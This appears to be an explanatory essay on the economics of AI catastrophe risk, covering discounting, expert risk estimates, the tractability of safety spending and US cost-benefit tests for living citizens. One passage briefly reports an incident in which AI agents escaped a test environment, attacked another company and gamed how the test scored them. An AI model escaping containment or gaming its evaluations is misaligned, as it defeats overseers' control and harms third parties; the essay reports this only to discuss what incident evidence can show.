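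In the forum post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that markets either did not expect transformative AI within that time or were badly mistaken.

Their evidence for the link comes from bond prices and professional forecasts covering 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average, though expected growth explained little of the overall movement in rates. They also describe cases where the link would not hold. If people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's, or if new products kept an extra dollar as useful as before, expected growth would give them no reason to save less. In those cases the growth term would disappear for consumption too, and the objection from richer descendants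 would lose its basis.

Newer research makes interest rates harder to interpret. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which some households gain much more from AI than others. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate in that model falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

Bond market data also point away from the simple prediction. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at US government bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, at some maturities by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

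On the standard theory, the market's reaction to the average release would mean that investors expected consumption to grow more slowly or thought an extreme outcome (extinction or an economy without scarcity) was less likely. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. For example, AI might shift wealth to people who save more, or make government debt safer by improving public finances. They conclude that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. So a low interest rate is weak evidence against short timelines, but the woman who expects to be rich still has good reason to save less.

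Growth also reduces how much well-being a person gives up when she pays for safety, and here the critics have a better argument. The left side of the survival condition, u′(c₀), measures this loss per dollar, and it falls as she becomes richer. At η = 2, if her consumption tripled before the danger arrived, spending a dollar on safety then would reduce her well-being by only a ninth as much as spending it now. She should therefore pay later, provided that later spending reduces the risk as well as earlier spending does.

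Whether growth should discount the benefit depends on whether the danger comes well after the boom or at about the same time. If it comes decades later, there is a strong case for leaving much of the spending to people who will be richer by then. If the same AI systems bring both at about the same time, waiting saves nothing, because research that takes years has to start before either arrives. One person might borrow against her future income to pay for the research now, but the world as a whole can't, because work done in 2036 can't be used in 2026.

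### Extinction risk as a reason for impatience

Another reason to discount a later benefit is that the recipient may die first, and people seem to respond to that possibility. Chow and colleagues cite research in Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In another study, people who learned earlier that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The evidence on dangers that everyone shares is weaker. Among 19 rich countries in the 1980s, those where people thought nuclear war more likely tended to save less, but that is only a correlation.

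Growiec and Prettner draw a paradoxical conclusion from this kind of impatience. In each period of their model, humanity faces a constant probability M of extinction, and each person faces a constant probability m of dying from some other cause. These risks are the only reasons to discount the future. Someone who cares only about herself multiplies the next period's well-being by (1 − M)(1 − m), the chance that she will be alive to enjoy it.

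Someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself also multiplies by 1 + b, where b is the birth rate. If the population stays the same size, births make up for individual deaths and only the extinction term, 1 − M, is left. Births can't make up for everyone dying, so this term remains however much people care about their descendants.

People become more impatient when they think extinction is more likely. With M at 0.1% a year, a benefit ten years away keeps 99% of its weight, but with M at 2% it keeps only 82%. Growiec and Prettner infer that a greater threat of extinction makes people less willing to invest in preventing it, and offer this as one explanation for why humanity spends so little on reducing such dangers.

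The inference goes beyond the model. M is fixed, and nobody in the model can spend money to reduce it, so the model includes no comparison of the cost of prevention with its benefit. It does show that a higher M lowers the value of any project that helps people only if humanity survives, such as a sea wall for 2080. If there is a 20% chance that everyone will die before then, the wall is worth 20% less. Taking AI risk seriously can therefore weaken the case for protection against slower dangers.

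AI safety spending is meant to reduce the probability of extinction. Growiec and Prettner make an exception to their paradox for interventions that people believe will reduce the risk, but this exception covers every safety programme that anyone would have a reason to fund. The paradox is then only a plausible claim about psychology, that people who hear extinction is likely and doubt that anything can be done may lose interest in the future altogether. This doesn't show that they should spend less, and in *The Economics of p(doom)* Growiec and Prettner call for immediate and substantial increases in AI safety research.

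The paradox can be stronger if the danger never passes. Suppose δ is 1% and the risk of extinction, M, is the same every year forever. The future is then worth about 1/(δ + M) years of present well-being, which is 50 years when M is 1% and 20 years when M is 4%. Surviving this year is worth less than half as much at the higher risk, because another disaster is likely to follow soon.

Even then, the incentive to prevent extinction rises with the annual risk, M, at first and falls only once M exceeds δ. For example, a programme that cuts the risk by a tenth in every year adds 0.8 years' worth of well-being if M is 0.1%, 2.6 if M is 1%, and 1.7 if M is 4%.

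In the two-period model, people face a single danger that they either survive or do not. V₁ does not depend on p in this model, so cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth the same whether the risk starts at 2% or 20%. A reader who thinks AI will remain dangerous for generations should use a lower V₁ than one who expects the danger to pass.

### Counting the same death twice

Suppose safety spending cuts the risk of a fatal catastrophe from 10% to 9%. In the two-period model, the benefit is 0.01 × βV₁. An analyst might mistakenly reduce this by 10% because people may not live to enjoy it, giving 0.009 × βV₁. With a starting risk of 50%, the same mistake would halve the estimated benefit.

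The extra discount for the chance that the catastrophe kills people is wrong because the one percentage point consists of cases in which the spending prevents those deaths.

Double counting can also overstate the benefit. If the analyst puts the risk into both the survival term and the discount factor, and lets the spending improve both, (1 − p)² replaces 1 − p. The squared term rises from 0.81 to about 0.828 as the risk falls, so the spending appears to be worth 0.018 × βV₁, nearly twice the correct amount.

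Beard and Kaczmarek, who draw on work by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, give a rule that avoids both errors. Only background risk, the part that the choice doesn't affect, belongs in the discount rate. For the risk that the choice does affect, the analysis should count all the well-being that people would lose. They cite the economist Nicholas Stern, who put the background risk of extinction at 0.1% a year in his review of climate policy. Over ten years, that rate reduces the benefit by only 1%.

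Jones also suggests including other existential risks in β. The AI risk that remains after the spending does not belong in β, because p(x) already includes it. A separate danger in the 2040s would lower V₁.

Ordinary deaths should also be counted only once. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, so deducting these deaths over ten years would reduce the benefit by nearly 8%. An analyst who multiplies today's population by the VSL should make a deduction like this, since some people alive now will die before the catastrophe. But the share of life-years that belongs to people alive today already excludes those who will have died of other causes, so adding their death rate to δ would remove them twice. Models of when to launch a powerful AI system treat ordinary deaths during the wait as a harm of delay, and should count them only once too.

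## Estimating the risk and what spending does to it

Counting a death twice can double or halve the estimated benefit of safety spending. Two other inputs can change the estimate by a factor of a hundred. One is the probability of an AI catastrophe in the next decade or so, on which experts disagree widely. The other is how much a given sum of money lowers that probability. Nobody has measured this effect, so every published figure for it is a judgement.

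Funders can still decide by working out the smallest cut in risk that would justify the cost, then asking whether the money could plausibly achieve it.

### What the estimates of risk count

People most often quote AI Impacts' surveys of machine learning researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in full in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. In the next round, from December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, and according to Portfolio about a quarter of respondents gave at least 25%.

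These answers are hard to use in a calculation about living people because the question combines death with a loss of power. People could survive that loss, perhaps even in prosperity, as Sienicki and Sienicki note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). The question also has no deadline. AI Impacts asked some respondents a version with a 100-year limit, and its *FAQ* describes the answers as similar, so either researchers expect nearly all the danger within a century or they pay little attention to the time span. Wording also affects the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked how good or bad the long-run effects of highly capable AI would be, respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a mean probability of 9%, well below the 16.2% from the other question.

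Shulman and Thornley cite two philosophers' estimates of the existential risk from AI. Toby Ord put it at 10% over the next century, and Joseph Carlsmith put it above 10% before 2070. Both figures again include outcomes that leave many people alive.

In May and June, a panel of experts and superforecasters answered a more relevant question, about how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert puts the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by 2030 it can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. A tenth of the population is about 800 million people, so the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion can be no higher.

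Other reports use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), 272 experts in a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic.

The highest near-term figures come from individuals. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts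 Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

| Who | Outcome | Time span | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None given | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe | By 2070 | More than 10% |
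| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | More than 10% |

Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard on the dangers of AI, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure. The campaign group Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former staff of leading AI companies, one of whom put the chance of extinction at about half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found the interviewees through its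 own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the larger surveys may also be unrepresentative, with too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

The panel's question is the most useful of these because it specifies both how many people die and by when. Its members have tended to underestimate AI progress, which is a reason to give the rapid scenario more weight than they might. A range of 0.1% to 10% covers most of the views above on the chance of a catastrophe that kills most people within ten years. A middle value of 1% is convenient for calculation, but no evidence favors it over other values in the range.

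### From a century to a decade

Many estimates of catastrophe risk cover a century, but the reply from near-term risk depends on the risk over the next decade or two. Shulman and Thornley convert a century estimate into a shorter-term one. They start with Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these dangers are independent, the chance of at least one of them occurring is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%.

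They then assume that the risk is the same in every decade. If it is x, humanity gets through ten decades with probability (1 − x)^10, so

1 − (1 − x)^10 = 17%

which gives x = 1.85%. By definition a global catastrophe kills at least five billion people, out of fewer than nine billion, so each person's chance of dying in it is at least 5/9. Shulman and Thornley conclude that an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

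They describe the 17% as a minimum because a pandemic could kill billions without being an existential catastrophe. But the AI part could be too high as an estimate of the risk to people alive today, since Ord's 10% includes futures in which AI takes control and leaves most people alive. That 10% over a century is equivalent to 1.05% a decade.

The assumption of a constant rate is a bigger problem. Ord got his 10% by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI within the century by a 20% chance that it would then lead to existential catastrophe. Someone who accepts the 20% but sees a 50% chance of human-level AI in the next ten years, with any catastrophe following at once, should put this decade's risk from AI at 10%, more than nine times what the constant rate gives. Someone who is sure that such AI is thirty years away should put it near zero.

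Shorter timelines therefore bring risk forward and also raise the total for the century, because AI that would otherwise have arrived after 2120, or never, arrives before then. Shulman and Thornley concede that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away, but they think better preparation would partly offset the greater danger later.

The panel's answers imply a risk that peaks less sharply than one might expect. In the rapid scenario, the risk is about 2% a decade until 2050 and about 1% a decade afterwards. These rates are approximate, since the medians for different dates may come from different people. Half of the century's AI risk falls after 2050, even though AI matches the best people by 2030 in this scenario. In the slow scenario, the rate is highest between 2030 and 2050, at about 0.5% a decade.

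### How much of the risk money could remove

The simplest way to express tractability is in percentage points of risk reduced per billion dollars. Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They think it would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They argue that if we imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit what we know about our own, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. Their best estimate is a reduction of 0.5 points. If the risk starts at 1.85%, the programme would remove 5% of it on the lower figure and 27% on the higher one.

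Neither figure comes from data, and we can learn little from either about AI in particular. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, about 3% of the costs they list. If we divide the 0.1-point cut in risk among the dangers in proportion to cost, AI spending removes 0.003 points. If we divide it in proportion to Ord's risk estimates, AI spending removes 0.056 points, 18 times as much.

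A "1% cut" can also mislead, because it could lower a risk of 1.85% to either 1.83% or 0.85%, and the second cut is 54 times as large. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) distinguishes these relative and absolute reductions. One of its examples is a biosecurity model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which assumes that $250 billion would reduce biological risk by 1% in relative terms. If the risk from engineered pandemics over a century is 3%, as Ord estimates, that is a reduction of 0.03 percentage points.

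It helps to break the cut into parts:

cut = starting risk × share that spending could ever remove × part of that share actually removed

If the starting risk is 1%, 20% of it can be removed, and a programme achieves half of what is possible, the programme cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Separating these three numbers makes it easier to see where people disagree. Two people might both put the risk at 10%, but one might think good research would solve most of the problem while the other thinks hardly anything can be done.

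The share of the risk that spending can remove could be small even if researchers do excellent work. Shulman and Thornley observe that when several developers could release a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to do so. Better safety methods don't help much if that developer ignores them. A law or treaty might help even then, so the removable share depends on which kinds of spending we consider.

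IDM reports that in the MIT study's model, cost-effective precautions lowered all 24 risks, but none fell below 5% and five stayed above 10%. Those five included dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks. The figures come from a model based on expert opinion, and they concern much smaller disasters than the deaths of billions. Still, the experts did not expect cost-effective precautions to remove most of the danger by 2030.

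### Why later money buys less

Present spending appears to be small. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts the worldwide total for 2024 at just over $100 million, but gives no source and doesn't break it down by governments, charities and companies. The total depends heavily on what counts as safety. When a company pays engineers to stop its model from deceiving customers, their work both reduces a danger and improves a product, and including their salaries could raise the total several times over. For comparison, Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion over ten years is about $1 billion a year. They mention $20 million in AI safety grants from the US National Science Foundation as a promising step.

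The next dollar may achieve much less than the average dollar. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in 2022 that the first $1 billion spent on reducing existential risk was probably very cost-effective. But he expected the world to spend at least tens of billions, perhaps hundreds of billions, over the following decades. A new donation comes at the end of that spending, where he guessed returns would be 10 to 100 times lower. He suggested that removing the first percentage point of risk might cost $10 billion, while the next could cost more than $100 billion.

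The same pattern appears if every doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk. The effect of the next dollar is then inversely proportional to the total already spent. A dollar added at $10 billion removes a tenth as much risk as one added at $1 billion, and a dollar added at $100 billion removes a hundredth as much. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion removes as much risk as going from $10 billion to $100 billion, at a tenth of the cost.

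Nobody knows whether AI safety follows this rule. Eli Lifland replied to Todd that the field may still be too immature to offer easy early successes. He was also unsure whether past work, apart from bringing people into the field, had done more good than harm. A new field can even have increasing returns at first, as its early researchers work out what the others should do.

Todd's argument also depends on when the danger comes. Money that arrives in 2045 can't reduce a risk that peaks in 2032, so someone who expects the danger soon should count only the spending that comes before it. That total is smaller, so the next dollar may do more. But returns also diminish when money has to be spent quickly. Training a researcher takes years, and ten times the budget next year won't produce ten times as many good ones.

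The figure of $100 million to $1 billion for a 0.01 percentage point cut in existential risk began as a proposal for how much funders should be willing to pay. People within effective altruism have since treated it as an estimate of what the work achieves, but a willingness to pay that much doesn't show that anyone can deliver the cut for that sum.

### From research results to a lower risk

For AI safety spending to change the probability of a catastrophe, the researchers it funds have to find a method that makes current systems safer, developers have to use that method, and it has to keep working on far more capable systems. Outsiders can check the first two steps by looking at papers, tests and company practice. The third step matters most, but no one can observe it until those systems exist.

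Failures of current AI systems show that safety work is needed, but not how much risk it removes. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to beat it. Inquiries like this can help developers prevent a similar escape, but even a perfect record of past incidents wouldn't show how much they lower the chance that billions of people die.

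Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that laboratory studies can show that a particular kind of failure happens, but can't by themselves show how likely extinction is, because many later steps must also go wrong. Likewise, a method that halves the rate of deception in a test halves the risk of catastrophe only if that kind of deception is the whole danger and the method works equally well outside the test.

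The remaining evidence is the opinion of informed people. In the December 2024 survey, 72% of researchers wanted more AI safety research, according to Portfolio. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, said in the Palisade interviews that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. These views deserve some weight because these people know the field well, but a researcher whose career is in AI safety is not a neutral judge of its value.

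### Thorstad's warnings applied to living people

Thorstad argues that supporters of work on existential risk overstate its value by treating a cut in one period's risk as a cut in the risk for all time. If the risk in each century is r, the chance of at least one catastrophe in N centuries is

1 − (1 − r)^N

For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk of extinction in every century would have to be less than two in a million. Making this century safer does little to reduce the risk in the ten million centuries that follow.

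Thorstad also objects that supporters ignore background risk. Someone saved from an engineered pandemic can still die in a nuclear war, so preventing the pandemic preserves less of the future than supporters assume. In the biosecurity model, ten billion people live on for a million years unless a catastrophe kills them. Thorstad shows that with a total risk of 20% a century, accounting for background risk makes the programme about 400 times less cost-effective. If the programme also lowers the risk only in the present century, it is about 2,000 times less cost-effective.

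Almost all of this reduction disappears when only present lives count, because people alive today have decades to lose rather than a million years. In the simple population where everyone lives to 80, people alive today who survive the next ten years will then have 35 years left on average. If a programme prevents a catastrophe at that point, a continuing risk of 20% a century would remove only about 5% of the life-years it saves them. If the risk stayed at 10% a decade, the loss would be about 21%. Estimates should include this loss, but it would rarely decide whether the spending is worthwhile.

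The difference between cutting the risk for one period and cutting it for all time matters more if spending only delays the catastrophe. Suppose the programme means that everyone dies in 2046 instead of 2036. In the same population, people alive today gain only 27% of the life-years they would have gained if the danger had passed for good. Shulman and Thornley avoid the mistake Thorstad describes, because they count only the cut in risk for a single decade. But they value each life saved as if the person then lived a normal lifespan, so their figures are too high for any programme that only delays the catastrophe.

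### Finding the break-even cut

The break-even method starts from the cost and works backwards to the smallest cut in risk that would justify it:

break-even cut = cost ÷ value of a one-point cut

Shulman and Thornley value a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, ten years from now, at about $517 billion to Americans alive today, or $5.17 trillion per percentage point. Their $400 billion programme therefore breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.077 points, or about 1 in 1,300. The 0.1-point cut they assume is a little above that threshold, and their best estimate of 0.5 points is well above it. A $10 billion AI safety programme would break even with a cut of only 0.0019 points, or about 1 in 52,000.

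Few people have useful intuitions about a chance of 1 in 52,000. It is easier to ask what share of the danger the money would have to remove, and the answer depends on how large the danger is:

| Cost of the programme | Risk 0.1% this decade | Risk 1% this decade | Risk 10% this decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1.9% of the risk | 0.19% | 0.02% |
| $100 billion | 19% | 1.9% | 0.19% |
| $1 trillion | Impossible | 19% | 1.9% |

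If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1%, spending $10 billion is justified if it cuts that risk by about one five-hundredth. That seems a modest requirement for a sum many times what the world appears to have spent in 2024. Spending $1 trillion would have to cut the risk by nearly a fifth. If the risk is only 0.1%, $1 trillion would not be justified even if it eliminated the risk entirely. The size of the risk can therefore decide whether a very large budget is justified, though it hardly matters for a small one.

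The test applies to each addition to a budget as well as to the total. If returns diminish quickly, a $100 billion programme could pass as a whole because its first $10 billion did most of the good, even if the last $50 billion was wasted. A government should stop when the next billion would fail the test, and to find that point it needs some estimate of how fast returns fall.

The spending also has to reduce the risk on net, because safety research could increase it, for instance by making a company confident enough to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose the risk is 1%, and a $10 billion programme has a 60% chance of removing a hundredth of that risk and a 40% chance of adding a hundredth to it. On average the programme removes 0.2% of the risk, just above the 0.19% it needs. At odds of 55 to 45, it would remove only 0.1% on average and fail the test.

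## Running a government cost-benefit test for living citizens

Shulman and Thornley estimate that cutting catastrophe risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $517 billion to Americans now alive. They use the kind of test that US agencies already run on road-safety and pollution rules. An analyst estimates how many deaths a measure would prevent, values the lives saved in dollars, discounts for delay and compares the result with the cost. The test excludes the value of future generations who would never be born if a catastrophe happened.

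### From a cut in risk to $517 billion

The five-step calculation starts with the 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of global catastrophe that Shulman and Thornley expect from their ten-year package of measures. It multiplies that cut by 5/9, the minimum chance that any given American would die if such a catastrophe occurred.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
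| American lives saved, on average | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, discounted at 7% for ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans alive today | 80% × $646 billion | $517 billion |

Most of these choices are deliberately cautious. The $7 million is the bottom of the US transport department's 2021 range for the value of a statistical life (VSL), and 7% was the highest discount rate the White House told agencies to use. Shulman and Thornley also assume that the government pays the whole cost on the first day of the decade and gets the whole benefit on the last. If the benefit came evenly over the decade, the $646 billion would rise to about $920 billion.

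The costs come from budget requests and published proposals. The largest item is $176 billion for pandemic preparedness, twice what the Biden administration requested for five years. A network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens would cost $122 billion. Nuclear measures and AI safety get up to $10 billion each, and the body that oversees the Biological Weapons Convention gets $0.8 billion. The total is $319.6 billion, rounded up generously to $400 billion for the test. At that cost, Americans alive today would get back about $1.30 for each dollar spent.

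The last step of the calculation mixes deaths with life-years. A VSL values every death equally, whatever the person's age, but the 80% is a share of life-years. The 330 million is also roughly the number of Americans alive now, so it already includes hardly anyone born later. A consistent count of deaths would exclude only the 6.45% of Americans whom Shulman and Thornley expect to die of other causes within the decade. That would leave about $604 billion, so $517 billion is a low estimate for anyone who accepts the VSL.

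### A less cautious case and a check in life-years

The same test gives a far larger benefit with the numbers that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable. These include their best estimate of the cut in risk, 0.5 points, and the transport department's main VSL for 2021, $11.8 million. With a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is

0.005 × $11.8 million × 330 million × 5/9 ÷ 1.03^10 ≈ $8.05 trillion

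which is just over 20 times the cost. That sum includes the benefit to Americans not yet born. With the 80% share, the benefit to those alive today is about $6.4 trillion, or 16 times the cost.

Most of the increase comes from the larger reduction in risk, which is the input with the least evidence behind it. Raising that reduction from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points multiplies the benefit by five, while the higher value of a statistical life and the lower discount rate together multiply it by about 2.5.

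They also run a check that values years of life instead of lives. Health economists often judge a treatment by its cost per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), and American researchers have long cited $50,000 as the most a QALY should cost. That threshold dates from the mid-1990s, and adjusting it for inflation and economic growth would give more than $100,000. At $100,000, with 14.6 billion American life-years at stake, the 0.1-point cut is worth

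0.001 × $100,000 × 14.6 billion × 5/9 ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $412 billion

The result is lower than $646 billion because the average American has about 44 years left to live, which at $100,000 per year comes to $4.4 million, less than the $7 million VSL.

At its rounded cost of $400 billion, the package barely passes this check, and only if benefits to future Americans count. People alive today receive 80% of the $412 billion benefit, or $329 billion, which exceeds the itemised cost of $319.6 billion but not the rounded cost. At the old $50,000 threshold, their benefit would be about $165 billion, and the package as a whole would fail. Shulman and Thornley believe that many of the measures would still pass, but they don't test them individually.

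### The AI part of the package

The 0.1 points are Shulman and Thornley's judgement about nuclear, biological and AI measures together, and measures against pandemics account for about 94% of the itemised cost. The pair also defend the pandemic measures separately, citing an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. The package could pass the cost-benefit test because of its biosecurity programmes even if the AI spending achieved nothing.

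The AI money therefore needs its own break-even test. If 0.1 points are worth $646 billion to all Americans, then $10 billion is worth spending when it removes at least

0.1 × 10 ÷ 646 ≈ 0.0015 points

or about 1 chance in 65,000. For Americans alive today, the threshold is the 0.0019 points given earlier. This arithmetic is not in the chapter, but it uses only the chapter's cautious inputs.

AI's share of the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is worth about $16 billion to living Americans if it is proportional to cost, and about $290 billion if it is proportional to Ord's risk estimates. The $10 billion in AI safety spending passes the cost-benefit test either way, but only narrowly in the first case. If AI safety research works only half as well per dollar as biosecurity, the spending would probably fail the test on the cautious inputs.

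The 5/9 figure is probably too low for AI. It is the smallest share of people killed that would count as a global catastrophe, and many of the people who fear AI most expect it to kill everyone. If they are right, each American's risk of death falls by as much as the risk of catastrophe does, and the break-even figure drops from 0.0019 to 0.0011 points.

### The values that US agencies use now

The VSL and discount rates that Shulman and Thornley used have both since changed. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page last updated in March 2026, gives a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars. Part of the rise from $11.8 million comes from growth in real incomes, and part comes from general inflation, which would also have raised the cost of the package.

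Circular A-4 is guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on how agencies should analyse regulations. The 2003 version told agencies to use discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell explains that the 2023 revision cut the main rate to 2% and dropped the 7% rate. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB rescinded that revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 circular.

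The change is in dispute. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports experts' objection that federal law requires peer review of such guidance. It adds that nearly ten months after President Trump's order, nobody had called for a review. One of the Environmental Protection Agency's tools still used a 2% discount rate by default, so staff had to enter the restored rates by hand.

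Circular A-4 covers regulations, but a research fund would be a spending programme. Circular A-94 covers those, and OMB has returned it to an even older version than A-4. In April 2025, OMB's director revoked the 2023 version of A-94 and restored the one from 1992 (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

In practice, 7% is once again an official rate and no longer just a cautious choice. The table shows what different values would mean for Americans alive today. Its last column gives the smallest cut in risk that would justify a $10 billion AI programme.

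| VSL | Discount rate | Cut from the package | Benefit to living Americans | Benefit ÷ $400 billion | AI break-even (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | 7% | 0.1 points | $517 billion | 1.3 | 0.0019 |
| $7 million | 3% | 0.1 points | $756 billion | 1.9 | 0.0013 |
| $14.2 million | 7% | 0.1 points | $1.05 trillion | 2.6 | 0.00095 |
| $14.2 million | 3% | 0.1 points | $1.53 trillion | 3.8 | 0.00065 |
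| $11.8 million | 3% | 0.5 points | $6.4 trillion | 16 | 0.00078 |

The break-even point for AI safety spending varies by a factor of about three depending on which official values are used. Opinions about how much risk the money would remove differ by far more, so a change of administration is unlikely to decide whether the spending passes a cost-benefit test. None of these discount rates allows for the explosive growth that some people expect from AI, but growth is a weak reason to discount the benefit of survival.

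### Posner, Matheny and the count of future lives

The idea of applying a standard cost-benefit test to the end of the world dates from *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, a 2004 book by Richard Posner, an American federal judge who also wrote on economics. Posner examined asteroids, climate change, bioterrorism and a hypothetical particle accelerator accident. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), an often scathing review of the book, recounts that he set superintelligent machines aside because he thought they would need decades of scientific progress to become a real threat.

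Posner mainly used what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divided the government's yearly spending on a danger by the loss it would cause, and treated the result as the yearly probability that would justify the spending. For a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans, he valued each life at $7 million and, according to the magazine Reason, added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, which brings the total to $1 quadrillion. Federal spending of $2 billion a year would then be the right amount if the yearly chance of such an attack were 2 in a million. Posner thought the chance was much higher and concluded that the government should spend more.

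Parson found that this method has a serious gap because it ignores what the money achieves. If nothing can reduce a danger, the right budget is zero, however large the danger is, and if a danger is easy to remove, a small budget may be enough. Shulman and Thornley avoid this problem by estimating the cut in risk directly, and the break-even method avoids it by calculating how large the cut must be to justify the spending. Both approaches then require a judgement about how much the spending can reduce the risk, and Posner did not have to make one.

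Posner gave future people a little weight. For an asteroid large enough to end humanity, he counted six billion deaths, then doubled the number to allow for people who would never be born. Jason Matheny, who later founded a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, gave future people much more weight. According to the abstract of his 2007 paper, *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, preventing extinction is worth as much as "all future human lives". The Lifeboat Foundation, which counts him among its advisers, reports that he put the cost of asteroid defence at about $2.50 per life-year saved.

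Shulman and Thornley think governments should reject the comparison between Matheny's $2.50 per life-year and a threshold of $100,000 per QALY, which is 40,000 times higher. Official thresholds and VSLs reflect what living people will pay for their own health and safety, while nearly all of Matheny's life-years belong to people who don't exist yet. If governments counted future people's life-years this way and funded everything that passed, they would spend more than most of their citizens would accept.

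Matheny also gave a figure for what asteroid defence is worth to the present generation. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes him as saying that ordinary VSLs would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on it even if humanity were going to die out within a generation anyway. Like the test for living citizens, this argument doesn't depend on counting later lives.

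### Whether a VSL suits a death that everyone shares

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from small risks that people face separately, using the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs or what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms. A catastrophe that kills most of humanity seems very different, and several writers doubt that the same value applies to both.

Posner cut the VSL by a factor of 100, to about $50,000, for chances of death below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such small risks. Parson replied that people often overestimate small risks when the danger is unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded. Posner's rule also makes the value of a life depend on whether the analyst counts in years or weeks, since a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 is a weekly risk of about 1 in 5 million. Most estimates of AI risk are far above one in a million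 anyway.

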